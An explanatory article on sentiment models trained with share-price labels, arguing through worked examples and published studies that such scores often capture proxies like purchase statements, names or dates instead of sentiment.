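# Text models trained on market movements: when a "sentiment" score measures something else

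## How prices come to label text

Sentiment analysis uses computers to estimate how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards its subject. Investment firms and researchers apply it to news stories, company reports and social media posts, usually hoping to predict share prices.

Most modern sentiment tools are classifiers, models that learn to sort texts into categories from examples. Each example pairs a text with a label, the answer the model should give. The obvious way to obtain labels is to ask people whether a text is positive or negative, but many finance researchers take them from the market instead. They mark a text "up" or "down" according to how a share price moved around or after the time the text appeared. Moradi-Kamali, Rajabi-Ghozlou and colleagues (2025), in *Market-Derived Financial Sentiment Analysis*, call these labels market-derived. Such a label records only the price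 movement, yet designers often still call the model's output a sentiment score. Whether that name fits depends on what the model learned to rely on in the text, which accurate price predictions alone cannot establish.

### The appeal of price labels

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Malo, Sinha and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, screened annotators for business knowledge to build the Financial PhraseBank. It has about 5,000 sentences and is the most commonly used hand-labelled collection in the field. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment Analysis with Annotators Instruction Assisted Prompting* (2025) reports that the annotators were unanimous on less than half of the sentences. On a subset of 150, pairs of annotators gave the same label 74.9% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% on telling positive from negative, but only 75.2% on telling positive from neutral.

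Price histories are cheap and cover every trading day. *FinGPT* (2023) labelled 582,734 news items by price changes, more than a hundred times the size of the PhraseBank. In *Using Stock Prices as Ground Truth in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Birbeck and Cliff labelled tweets by the next hour's price and remarked that the method yields a large data set "with little effort".

Some researchers also argue that price labels are better than human ones, not only cheaper. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2025), in *FinMarBa*, open with a PhraseBank sentence reporting that a company's half-year net loss had widened from €2.3 million to €4.8 million. Annotators marked it negative, but the share price rose the next day. Lefort and colleagues treat this as a failure of human labelling because they think financial sentiment should depend on how the market perceives a text, not on its semantics. That is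 reasonable for someone who wants to trade on the result. But the annotators had not misread the sentence, which does report bad news. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) explains that they were told to rate each sentence by the short-term price reaction they expected, so even the human labels were partly a guess about prices, made without knowing the actual reaction.

The confusion starts when researchers treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. For example, *Text Mining of Stocktwits Data for Predicting Stock Prices* (2021), which uses messages from a social network for investors, explicitly assumes that if a stock rose on a given day, that day's messages about it were positive.

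### How one label is made

In a hypothetical example, somebody posts "Solid quarter from Acme, margins look healthy" at 2.20 pm on a Tuesday. A labelling script uses the text only to identify the company. It looks up Acme's share price at the time of the post, $50.00, and at the end of a window the researcher has chosen, say 24 hours, when the price is $50.60. The change is (50.60 − 50.00) / 50.00, or +1.2%. Because the change is above zero, the script labels the post "up".

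Nearly every step here involves a choice, and the choices change the answer:

- Under the rule in *FinGPT*, only a rise above 2% counts as "Positive", so the Acme post would miss the mark.
- *Stock Movement Prediction with Financial News using Contextualized Embedding from BERT* (2021) adjusts each return for the movement of the market as a whole. If the market gained 2% that day, Acme's +1.2% becomes roughly −0.8%. The post might then get no label at all, because the training set keeps only the top and bottom 15% of returns.
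- Lefort and colleagues compare the next day's change with the same asset's previous five years. A change above the 60th percentile is positive and one below the 30th is negative.
- Moradi-Kamali and colleagues drop the fixed window. They set an upper price, a lower price and a time limit, and the label depends on which of these the price path reaches first.

The post expresses the same attitude under all four rules. The overall balance of labels can also depend mostly on the rule and little on the texts. Lefort and colleagues report 42% positive, 31% negative and 26% indecisive headlines, and they take the surplus of positives as a sign that the data reflect real markets. Their cut-offs alone would produce about 40%, 30% and 30% over any ordinary run of days.

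### What training rewards

For each text the model returns a score s between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. The usual loss for classifiers is log loss, also called cross-entropy. With y = 1 for "up" and y = 0 for "down", the loss on one text is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Suppose that a share q of the texts in a group the model cannot tell apart preceded a rise. Their average loss is −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)]. The derivative with respect to s is zero when q/s = (1 − q)/(1 − s), so the loss is lowest at s = q. Statisticians call log loss strictly proper because the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the prediction equals the true probability, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches P(price rises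 | text), the probability of a rise given everything in the text.

Suppose an enthusiastic kind of post precedes a price rise 53% of the time. The score that gives the lowest average loss for these posts is 0.53. A score of 0.9 might describe the enthusiasm better, but it would raise the average loss (in natural logarithms) from 0.691 to 1.138, and training would correct it. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) labels news by three-day returns and defines the "sentiment score" as the model's probability that the return label is positive.

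Sentiment can still affect such a score, but only as far as it helps to predict the price beyond everything else in the text. For example, posts that mention a raised profit forecast might precede a price rise 58% of the time, and all other posts 46% of the time, whatever their tone. If favourable posts mention raised forecasts more often, prices might rise after 54% of favourable posts and 48% of unfavourable ones. The best score would still be 0.58 or 0.46, depending only on whether the post mentions a raised forecast.

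Real models only approximate this ideal. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) stresses that minimising log loss within a restricted family of models need not give correct probabilities. Berta and colleagues note that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a specific task) often distorts the probabilities. Neither error moves the score towards sentiment in particular. A model first trained on human sentiment labels may keep some of what it learned from them, but that would not come from the price labels.

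### Label, named concept and feature

The label is the answer in the training data, here "up" or "down". The named concept is what the designers say the score measures, here sentiment. A feature is anything in the text that moves the score, such as the mention of a raised forecast. A proxy is a feature that predicts the label but is not the named concept.

A model can learn a proxy for sentiment even when the labels record sentiment correctly. In an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict positive sentiment whenever "ambiance" appeared.

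Labels derived from the market record price movements, not sentiment. A model could predict every price movement correctly and still be a poor measure of sentiment. High accuracy on held-out data, the examples that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing, shows that the model predicts the label, but not which feature of the text it relies on.

### Where proxies come from

A feature of a text can become associated with a price movement in three ways.

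- The feature and the price have a causal link. A post by a public figure can move a market within minutes, as Moradi-Kamali and colleagues observe, so wording typical of that person may predict the price whatever attitude it expresses.
- The feature and the price share a cause or a date. Birbeck and Cliff suspect that two large falls in Twitter's share price filled their training data with "sell" labels, and any topic people happened to discuss on those days would have picked up the same label.
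- The association is chance. A word that turns up in twenty posts may precede fifteen rises by luck.

All three are likely because prices are hard to predict. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, explain that the signal is weak because traders compete to exploit any predictable movement and so tend to remove it, leaving mostly the effect of news that nobody foresaw. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with far stronger models in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, where they trained language models with rewards based on realised returns. For their main test, they kept only cases in which the evidence available beforehand supported the later price move. In the latest test period, a simple rule that bets on recent trends continuing scored 42.5 out of 100 on the selected cases and 28.3 on all candidates.

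In such conditions, sentiment has little influence on the score. Anyone can see that a post is enthusiastic, so traders have probably already acted on much of what its tone conveys. In the 53% example above, a constant guess of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693, and the correct score lowers it only to 0.691. Any feature that predicts the price slightly better, whether or not it affects the price, lowers the loss more.

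When many texts share a date, a dataset has fewer independent price labels than it appears to. Birbeck and Cliff collected 1,474,747 tweets about five companies over two years, or nearly 600 tweets per company for each of about 500 trading days. Tweets about a company from the same hours share the same price movement, so one afternoon's fall in price can produce hundreds of "down" labels that amount to a single observation.

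A word can also appear to predict the price by chance. A word with no connection to the price that appears in 100 independent posts will precede a rise in 50 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a true effect of three percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance. Birbeck and Cliff extracted 165,286 word features from a single year of tweets about Apple, and had just under 50,000 after filtering. If none of those had a real link to the price, a test that wrongly passed one word in a thousand would pass about fifty. Testing on a later period removes many of these accidental matches, though Kelly and Xiu add that markets change, so a pattern that fails later may have been real while it lasted.

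### Shortcut learning

Researchers knew that models could succeed for the wrong reason long before anyone trained one on share prices. Their names for this included dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped these cases under the term "shortcut learning" and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another system appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

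Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learns to use position and ignore shape. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement does not reveal this, because both rules give the right answer. Revealing it requires pictures that break the arrangement, and on those the network does no better than guessing. Cross-entropy loss contributes to the problem because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

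Proxies in market-trained text models fit this account, but they may be harder to detect. The hospital token stops working at a new hospital, and the drop in accuracy reveals the shortcut. Wording about raised forecasts might keep predicting prices for years. It would predict the label well and fail only as a measure of sentiment, so accuracy might never drop.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) restates the idea for text classifiers, separating a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a model trained on the collection does not necessarily rely on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance by editing suspect patterns out of the sentences and measuring how the predictions changed. They confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine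 of ten candidate patterns, and that RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same sentences, relied on six.

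## Purchase intent in place of sentiment: a worked example

Suppose that posts in which the author reports buying shares tend to precede a price rise, and that a model trained on price labels learns this. The model's score then depends on purchase intent, meaning a statement that the author is buying, has just bought or plans to buy. The designers nevertheless call the score sentiment, a name that seems to fit because people who like a company often buy its shares.

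This example is constructed, and no published system is known to have made exactly this substitution. The nearest is *Text Mining of Stocktwits Data for Predicting Stock Prices*, whose models learned from price-labelled messages. The researchers also fine-tuned their language model on the Financial PhraseBank, where it reached 84% accuracy with two labels. They attributed the difference in results to the PhraseBank's labels being "based on sentiment", unlike their own. The comparison does not show which wording the price-trained model relied on.

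### Liking a company and buying its shares

Someone can dislike a company and still buy its shares ("This company is a mess, bought 200 shares anyway"), or admire a company and decide not to buy ("Great firm, far too expensive for me"). Both positions make sense, because shares in a bad company can be cheap and shares in a good one can be overpriced.

Researchers who study customers have also found that attitude and intent can differ. Atouati, Lu and Sozio (2020), in *Negative Purchase Intent Identification in Twitter*, looked for tweets from people who said they would not buy from British Airways again. They give examples of all four combinations of attitude and intent. One customer enjoyed the last flight but can no longer afford the airline, while another finds the staff rude but always flies with it in Europe. Volunteers labelled 11,684 tweets and found 1,096 that expressed negative intent.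 This intent was usually expressed in one or two words and their immediate neighbours, as in "never flown since". A classifier can probably detect such a short phrase more easily than an attitude spread over a whole post.

It is less clear how often purchase intent and sentiment differ. Adel, Chen and Chen (2017), in *Ranking Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Purchase Stage Identification*, labelled 106,474 tweets about phones, tablets and watches by stage of purchase, from first awareness to having bought. They labelled unhappiness with a product separately, and only 15 tweets showed both unhappiness and a purchase stage. This low count is not strong evidence that the two rarely mix, because both were rare to begin with. About 2.9% of the tweets showed a purchase stage and 0.5% showed unhappiness, so about 15 would show both even if the two were unrelated.

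### Why buying language might precede a rise

The simplest explanation is that the buying itself pushes the price up. One author buying 200 shares will not move a large company's share price, so many people would have to buy at once, or readers would have to copy the author.

The best-known case is GameStop, an American video game retailer. In January 2021, users of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets bought its shares together to hurt hedge funds that had bet against the company. In *From Reddit to Wall Street*, Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues (2021) counted posts in which users showed that they had money at stake, often with a screenshot of their holdings. These posts kept increasing during the eleven days between the first price spike and the next, although returns did not. The total number of posts on the forum followed the price with a delay. This order of events fits the idea that committed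 buyers drove the price. However, this is a single episode, famous because the price rose so sharply, and the count includes posts showing off old gains and losses as well as new purchases.

*Skin in the game* (Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon, 2019) offers broader evidence from Seeking Alpha, a website that requires contributors to disclose whether they hold a position in the shares they write about. Contributors' positions were related to returns around publication, even after controlling for the information in the article and other news. So a stake can matter separately from the rest of the text. But a disclosed holding is not a new purchase, and readers may find a contributor with money at risk more credible.

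Sultan (2026), in *The Conversation Turns First*, measured tone and stance separately in comments on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events. Stance means whether a comment favours or opposes a particular outcome. Sultan added tone, stance and the amount of discussion to a model that already used the recent direction of trading. These additions only slightly improved the model's ranking of the direction of later buying, from 0.780 to 0.788 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sultan treats this as an association, not a cause. Someone who favours an outcome in a comment may not buy it, and the test concerned which outcome people bought, not whether its price rose.

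A second explanation is that the price rises first and people then talk about having bought. Lucchini and colleagues found this pattern too. Posts showing a stake in GameStop increased tenfold on the day of the first spike, when the share price rose 57%. *Is All That Talk Just Noise?* (Antweiler and Frank, 2001) cites earlier work on message boards, which found that recommended shares had typically already done well.

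A rally can create a proxy only if the label's window includes part of the rally from before the post, or if the rally continues after the post. Starting the window at the moment of posting removes the first possibility but not the second. Purchase statements can also be associated with falling prices. In 2000, the index of internet companies that Antweiler and Frank followed lost more than 40%, yet messages about those companies stayed more bullish than messages about the firms in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Antweiler and Frank suggest that some investors believed in buying whenever the price dipped. In a market like that, many purchase statements would have preceded further falls.

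Finally, some people post because they want the price to rise. *Statement On Jury's Verdict In Trial Of Steven M. Gallagher* (Ryan, 2025) describes a US Securities and Exchange Commission case against Gallagher. Between December 2019 and October 2021, he urged his Twitter followers to buy shares he already held, then sold his own while still recommending them. The jury accepted the fraud claim for all 31 stocks at issue, according to *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (Bloomberg, 2025). *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a judge refused him a new trial in June 2026.

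LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* summarises a 2017 study by Thomas Renault, which found that sudden bursts of tweets about very small companies coincided with a return 6.5% above the market benchmark that day, followed by a loss of 2.5% relative to the benchmark over the next five days. A label covering the day itself would usually be "up", and one covering only the following days would usually be "down". Promoters' posts also differ from ordinary purchase statements because they mostly tell other people to buy, and the promoter may be selling, as Gallagher was.

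Each explanation has some support, but none of these studies directly tests the example's assumption that purchase statements predict a rise among posts with the same attitude. The average effect is probably small. In their working paper, Antweiler and Frank found that messages had no special ability to forecast returns. The published version, Antweiler and Frank (2004), reports a statistically significant but economically small effect on returns. The 60% figure in the following table is therefore generous.

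### A table of 1,000 posts

The example below uses 1,000 invented posts, sorted by the author's attitude and by whether the author states a purchase. "Not favourable" covers neutral and unfavourable posts.

| Attitude | Purchase stated | Posts | Followed by a rise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Yes | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Favourable | No | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Not favourable | Yes | 100 | 60 | 60% |
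| Not favourable | No | 300 | 135 | 45% |

Of the 600 favourable posts, 315 (52.5%) preceded a price rise, compared with 195 (48.75%) of the 400 others. A researcher who looked only at attitude would conclude that sentiment predicts the price.

The rows show that a post's attitude doesn't help predict a rise once we know whether the post states a purchase. Whatever their attitude, posts that state a purchase precede a rise 60% of the time, and other posts do so 45% of the time. Favourable posts precede a rise more often overall only because half of them state a purchase, compared with a quarter of the others.

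A rule that predicts a rise after every favourable post and a fall after every other post is right 315 + 205 = 520 times, or 52%, just above the 51% achieved by predicting a rise every time. A rule that uses purchase statements instead is right 240 + 330 = 570 times, or 57%. Adding attitude to this rule cannot improve it, because attitude makes no difference among posts with a purchase statement or among those without one.

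The gap is wider in log loss, which training reduces. A constant score of 0.51 gives an average loss of 0.6929. The best score based on attitude lowers it to 0.6923, and the best score based on purchase statements lowers it to 0.6821, an improvement about sixteen times as large.

Logistic regression, a standard classifier, shows what a model would learn from both features together. It adds up a weight for each feature present and converts the total into a probability p:

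ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × favourable + c × purchase

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For posts with neither feature, p should be 0.45, so a = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. For posts that state a purchase but are not favourable, p should be 0.60, so a + c = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Subtracting gives c = 0.61. Being favourable changes neither probability, so b = 0. These weights reproduce the share of rises in all four rows, which minimises log loss.

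With attitude as its only feature, the regression gives a favourable attitude a weight of 0.15. Adding the purchase feature reduces that weight to zero. In a real sample of 1,000 independent posts with these underlying probabilities, the weight on attitude would usually fall between about −0.26 and +0.26 because of chance, rather than being exactly zero.

The trained model gives every post with a purchase statement a score of 0.60 and every other post 0.45. Favourable posts average 0.525 and posts that are not favourable average 0.4875, so a designer who checks whether favourable posts score higher will find that they do.

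Yet the score is a poor measure of attitude. If the designer treats scores above 0.5 as favourable, the model classifies 600 of the 1,000 posts correctly, the same number as if it called every post favourable. It also ranks the two posts from the start of this section in the wrong order, giving "a mess, bought 200 shares anyway" 0.60 and "great firm, far too expensive for me" 0.45. The designer could see the pattern by reading the highest-scoring posts, which all mention a purchase.

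Even the weak link with attitude depends on who is posting. On a forum of bargain hunters, a quarter of the same 600 favourable posts and half of the 400 others might state a purchase. With the same probabilities of a rise, the model would still predict prices correctly 56.75% of the time, almost as often as before. But favourable posts would have an average score of 0.4875 and the others 0.525. This is the reverse of what a sentiment measure should show, and checking the model's accuracy on prices would hardly reveal it.

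### Datasets that record intent

Checking for this substitution in real posts requires separate labels for attitude and purchase. Alvarez, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) come close to providing them in *Turning Stocks into Memes*. They collected 100,069 comments from r/wallstreetbets threads that mentioned GameStop between January and March 2021, then labelled a random 5,000 of them for both "intent" and "support". Intent records whether the commenter plans to buy GameStop shares or has already bought them, and support records whether the commenter backs the company or the campaign around it.

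In this collection, annotators agreed more closely about purchase intent than about support. Two people independently labelled 3,000 of the comments, and their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.81 for intent and 0.72 for support. An outside annotator labelled 100 comments and reached 0.76 for intent and 0.65 for support against the agreed labels.

The annotators marked 983 comments "Yes" for intent and 2,473 "Yes" for support, so at least 1,490 comments expressed support without clearly stating a purchase. At least one comment was marked "Yes" for intent and "No" for support. Its writer owns 0.02 of a GameStop share, thinks the momentum is "pretty much done" and feels bad for people who paid more than $200. The intent label is therefore slightly broader than purchase intent as defined here, since it includes people who are only holding shares.

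The two labels go with different words. In a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, the strongest signs of intent included "bought", "holding" and "buying more", while the strongest signs of support included "hold", "moon" and "love". RoBERTa, a more capable language model, identified comments showing clear intent with an F1 score of 0.805, where 1 would mean it found them all with no false alarms. A text model can therefore learn to recognise purchase statements, and if those statements also predicted the price, a model trained on price labels could learn to use them.

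The task is harder when most texts are about something else. In the tweets about phones and watches, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.30 overall, but 0.77 on the tweets where both saw a purchase stage or unhappiness. They mostly disagreed about whether a tweet expressed either.

*TweetFinSent* (Pei, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2022) includes buying in its definition of sentiment. Each of its 2,113 tweets is labelled for one share. "Positive" means the tweet's author has gained or expects to gain from the share, and "negative" means the author has lost or expects to lose. There are 816 positive, 1,030 neutral and 267 negative tweets. The average kappa was 0.67, and raw agreement rose from 77.5% to 88.5% after annotators discussed their conflicts with a third person.

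Pei and colleagues made this dataset because ordinary sentiment tools gave answers they considered wrong for investors. One tweet about the finance company SoFi reads "Not touching it. I love the company though." A standard Twitter sentiment model called it positive, but the annotators labelled it negative. Conversely, under their guidelines, an author who reports that Tesla's revenue disappointed but plans to "still buy at the dip" counts as positive. When someone sold one share to buy two others, the share sold counted as negative and the two bought as positive.

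Vader, a widely used tool that scores text from a list of emotional words, classified 47.6% of the test tweets correctly. Labeling every tweet neutral would do about as well, judging by the full dataset. Adding financial terms to the list raised accuracy to 58.1%, and the best model, which Pei and colleagues fine-tuned on their own labels, reached 72.3%.

The choice of dataset therefore affects what a test can reveal. A model that responded only to purchase statements would be marked correct on *TweetFinSent* for calling the Tesla tweet positive, because its guidelines treat an intention to buy as evidence of positive sentiment. The separate labels from Alvarez and colleagues could show this limitation, because many supportive comments do not state a purchase.

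### Whether willingness to buy is sentiment

A finance researcher might object that the model in the table has not replaced sentiment with purchase intent, because "investor sentiment" in finance often refers to how willing people are to buy. On this view, the model measures the kind of sentiment that matters, since people trading shares don't need to know whether an author finds a company likeable.

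The objection has a long history behind it. Antweiler and Frank labelled 1,000 messages by hand as buy, hold or sell (25.2%, 69.3% and 5.5%) and used them to train classifiers, which they ran on more than 1.5 million messages. They then combined the results into a measure of "bullishness" for each period. With B buy messages and S sell messages, their first version was

(B − S) / (B + S)

and their preferred version was

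ln[(1 + B) / (1 + S)]

Three buy messages and one sell message score 0.5 on the first measure, and so do thirty buy messages and ten sell messages. On the second measure, the score rises from 0.69 to 1.04 because it also reflects how many people are posting. Antweiler and Frank saw that these formulas give "bullish" different meanings and asked whether the measure should represent the average sentiment of the people posting. Neither formula measures whether those people like the company.

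*Social contagion and asset prices* (2021), which also studies r/wallstreetbets, uses "sentiment" in a third sense. It classifies posts by whether they express a belief that the price will rise or fall. Expecting a rise is different from buying, since people can expect one but have no money to invest, or can hold a tiny stake with little hope for it, like the owner of 0.02 of a GameStop share.

The objection is right about usage. The designers of the model in the table could reasonably call its output investor sentiment if they defined that as stated willingness to buy, but this would be a different claim and would need different evidence. The model classifies all 1,000 posts correctly when judged against purchase statements, but only 600 when judged against attitude, which is no better than calling every post favourable. A designer who chooses the definition only after seeing what the model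 learned can make almost any proxy look like the intended concept.

The difference also matters to anyone who uses the score. A rise in a measure of attitude would suggest that people think better of the company, which might interest its managers or customers. But if the score measures purchase statements, a rise means only that more people say they are buying.

Price labels also do not guarantee that the score will continue to measure willingness to buy. The model uses purchase statements because they predict price rises in its training data. If they stopped predicting rises, as they might in a long decline where people kept buying as prices fell, retraining would reduce their weight. The score would then no longer reflect willingness to buy, even if people were just as willing as before.

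## Tweets labelled by the next hour's price

The model in the constructed example had only two features, whereas real models can have thousands of words as features. Birbeck and Cliff described an early one openly enough for outsiders to examine. They labelled each tweet about a company "Buy" if the share price rose over the following hour and "Sell" if it fell. They state that this label does not refer to the sentiment in the tweet. But they also propose that the price may be a better indication of sentiment than the opinions people express, and they describe the trading program as analysing tweets "for their sentiment".

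Birbeck and Cliff label tweets by price because, they argue, traders' own words are biased. They cite research finding that investors who marked their posts "Hold" were positive about the share, and that tweets used more than twice as many positive words as negative ones. Price labels avoid those biases. But they tested their scores only by predicting prices and trading on the predictions, never against readers' judgements of the tweets, so their results cannot show that the scores measure opinion any better.

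### From tweets to a list of words

From 25 candidate companies, the researchers chose the five that traders tweeted about most: Apple, Tesla, Twitter, Facebook and Netflix. They collected nearly 1.5 million tweets containing the companies' "cashtags", symbols such as $AAPL that mark a post as being about a share. They then removed the 23.9% of tweets that had three or more cashtags, which were mostly spam. They used tweets from 2015 and 2016 for training and validation (comparing versions of a model before the final test) and kept those from 2017 for the final test.

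They did not tag the words by grammatical type, because they were looking for wording that went with price changes, not for "actual sentiment". To find such wording, they ranked each company's words with the chi-squared test. This sorts tweets into four groups, according to whether they contain the word and whether their label is Buy or Sell. It then compares the number of tweets in each group, N, with the number expected if word and label were unrelated, E, and adds up the results:

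χ² = Σ (N − E)² / E

Suppose there are 10,000 tweets, half of them Buy and half Sell, and 200 contain the word "timcook". If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 100 of the 200 would be Sell. If 140 are Sell and 60 are Buy, χ² is 2 × 40²/100 + 2 × 40²/4,900, or 32.7. For an unrelated word, χ² would exceed 10.8 only about one time in a thousand, provided the tweets are independent.

A naive Bayes classifier then combines the words. It starts from the overall balance of labels and adds a weight for each word in the tweet:

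ln[P(Buy | tweet) / P(Sell | tweet)] = ln[P(Buy) / P(Sell)] + Σ ln[P(word | Buy) / P(word | Sell)]

In the example, the weight of "timcook" is about ln(60/140), or −0.85. If no other word in a tweet affects the result, the tweet gets a 0.30 probability of Buy, whether it praises or attacks Tim Cook.

With the 5,000 highest-ranked words, this classifier labelled 65.1% of the validation tweets correctly, the best result from 100 combinations of classifier, ranking method and number of words. Picking the best of 100 inflates the figure, but probably not by much, since naive Bayes with chi-squared ranking scored at least 62.8% with every number of words tested. The ranking method mattered far more. When Birbeck and Cliff ranked words by mutual information, another measure of dependence, naive Bayes never got above 54.2%, a difference they do not explain.

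### How a name becomes a Sell word

In the real data, "timcook" did become a Sell word for Apple, although it is just the name of the company's chief executive at the time and expresses no attitude. Birbeck and Cliff also report that some words took opposite signs for rival companies, which they call opposite "sentiments". Such a reversal may make sense, since a successful product launch can help one company and hurt its competitor. But it would also happen if a word was common on a day that was bad for one company and good for the other.

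People mostly mention a chief executive around particular events, such as a product launch or an interview. If the 200 "timcook" tweets came from just ten hours, with 20 tweets in each, and Apple's price fell after seven of the ten, the counts would still be 140 and 60, and χ² would still be 32.7. But the data would contain only ten price movements, and a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time. The χ² cannot distinguish a word with a causal link to the price from one that shares a date with a price movement or matches it by luck. Being among the top 5,000 words is also weak evidence of a link, because 5,000 words would be selected even if none had one.

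The association between a name and price movements can also weaken or reverse. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, give the example of Cathie Wood, a fund manager known for buying fast-growing companies. News about her trading seemed to go with rises in the shares of such companies before 2022, but the association weakened or reversed in 2022 and 2023. The review gives no figures for this. If the review is right, a model trained on the earlier period would have learned to treat her name as positive and would have continued to do so after the association changed.

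Birbeck and Cliff varied the length of the training period from one month to twelve and found that accuracy peaked at around three months, so adding older tweets made the predictions worse. This would be expected if the model relied on passing events, since names and topics go out of date much faster than words like "terrible". But the market's response to the same news can also change, so the result isn't proof. Zhang and Zhang point out that strong employment figures may lift share prices in one year and lower them in another, when investors fear higher interest rates.

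In January 2017 the trading program placed 120 orders for Twitter's own shares, and 111 (92.5%) were to sell, although the price rose over the month. This result led Birbeck and Cliff to suspect the two large price falls in their training data of causing the bias towards selling.

Two falls can have so much influence because people tweet far more when a price is collapsing. The extra Sell tweets raise P(Sell) in the formula above, which lowers the score of every later tweet, and they give a negative weight to the words used on those days. The published results do not separate the two effects, but either one makes a run of Sell orders in January 2017 poor evidence that people disliked Twitter at the time.

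### The trading test

Six times each trading day, the program pooled the past hour's tweets about a company, bought or sold 100 shares, and closed the position an hour later. Birbeck and Cliff left out Netflix because it had too few tweets. The "always buying" column below is calculated from their order counts and assumes that no price ended an hour unchanged.

| Share | Orders | Sell orders | Correct | Correct if always buying | Monthly return |
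|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 120 | 69 | 77 (64.2%) | 56 | 5.44% |
| Tesla | 120 | 41 | 68 (56.7%) | 63 | 9.68% |
| Twitter | 120 | 111 | 58 (48.3%) | 65 | 1.0% |
| Facebook | 108 | 85 | 50 (46.3%) | 65 | −3.12% |
| All | 468 | 306 | 253 (54.1%) | 249 | 5.18% |

Birbeck and Cliff calculate that the probability of doing this well would be 3.57% if every trade were a coin toss. To allow for the possibility that they had happened to pick a good month, they multiply this by 85/20, since the test covered 20 of 85 trading days. The result is 15.2%, which they call low but "not negligible". The true figures are slightly higher, because 3.57% is the chance of getting *more than* 253 right. The chance of getting at least 253 right is 4.4%, which raises the second figure to about 18.5%.

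A coin toss is also a weak baseline in a rising market. Buying every time would have been right 249 times, four fewer than the model. Because large technology shares often rise and fall together, the 468 trades amount to fewer than 468 independent tests.

Apple is the exception. Coin flips would get at least 77 of 120 right only about 0.1% of the time, and would do so for at least one of four companies about 0.5% of the time. Birbeck and Cliff also tested the method on Apple for December 2016 and made 3.86%, but that month was part of the two years they had used to develop it. The Apple tweets may therefore have contained a real pattern, though it could have been a pattern in names and events.

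The profits are less impressive than they look. The four returns average 3.25%, so the overall 5.18% presumably gives more weight to the shares that needed more money to trade. Apple's total gain of $729.50 is about six cents per share per trade, on a share costing up to $122, and trading costs above six cents would have turned that gain into a loss. Birbeck and Cliff subtract 0.96% a month for costs, but at the rate they cite, that covers only one purchase and one sale, and there were 120 of each.

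### Tweets from the same hour on both sides of the split

The 65.1% in validation and the 54.1% in trading aren't directly comparable, so the drop may not mean that the model had learned something that did not last. The first figure counts tweets and the second counts trades, so an hour with 500 tweets counts 500 times in the first and once in the second. Birbeck and Cliff also do not say which companies the 65.1% covers, and if it covers only Apple, there is hardly any drop to explain.

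The way the data was split may also have inflated the validation figure. Birbeck and Cliff used 80% of the 2015 and 2016 data for training and 20% for validation, but they don't say whether they split it by date or at random. They mention training on "a sample of 80%" of one year's Apple tweets, which suggests a random split but doesn't confirm it.

Randomly dividing the tweets between training and validation would be a serious problem with hourly labels. Two tweets posted five minutes apart share 55 of the 60 minutes that determine their labels, so they nearly always get the same label. If an hour has ten tweets about a company, the chance that a given validation tweet has none of the other nine in the training data is about one in two million. The model could learn from eight of the tweets that this hour's topic goes with Sell and then label the other two correctly, but this would not help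 it with tweets from January 2017.

*Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Stock Prices Using Social Media* (Ranawat and Giani, 2021) may be an extreme case. Ranawat and Giani joined all the tweets about Apple from each of 48 days, then cut each day's text into 100 pieces that kept the day's label. They divided the resulting 4,800 examples 70/20/10 into training, test and validation sets, but do not say whether they kept each day's pieces in the same set. If they shuffled the pieces before dividing them, about 70 from each day went into the training set and 20 into the test set, so the model only had to recognise the day to get the label right.

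Test accuracy was 74.6%, rising to 76.1% after tuning. Always guessing the more common label would have given about 58%. The average tone of a day's tweets, as measured by Vader, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the next day's price direction. Ranawat and Giani conclude that their network had found subtler patterns. With only 48 independent labels, the network is at least as likely to have memorised the days.

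Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, measured how much the division between training and test data can matter, using social media posts labelled as rumours or not. On 1,490 tweets, a simple word-based classifier had an F1 score of 85.0 out of 100 with a random division and 56.4 when they trained it on earlier tweets and tested it on later ones. On a larger collection of Chinese posts, the score fell from 90.1 to 77.9. Some of the decline may come from changes in what rumours are about rather than from leaked answers.

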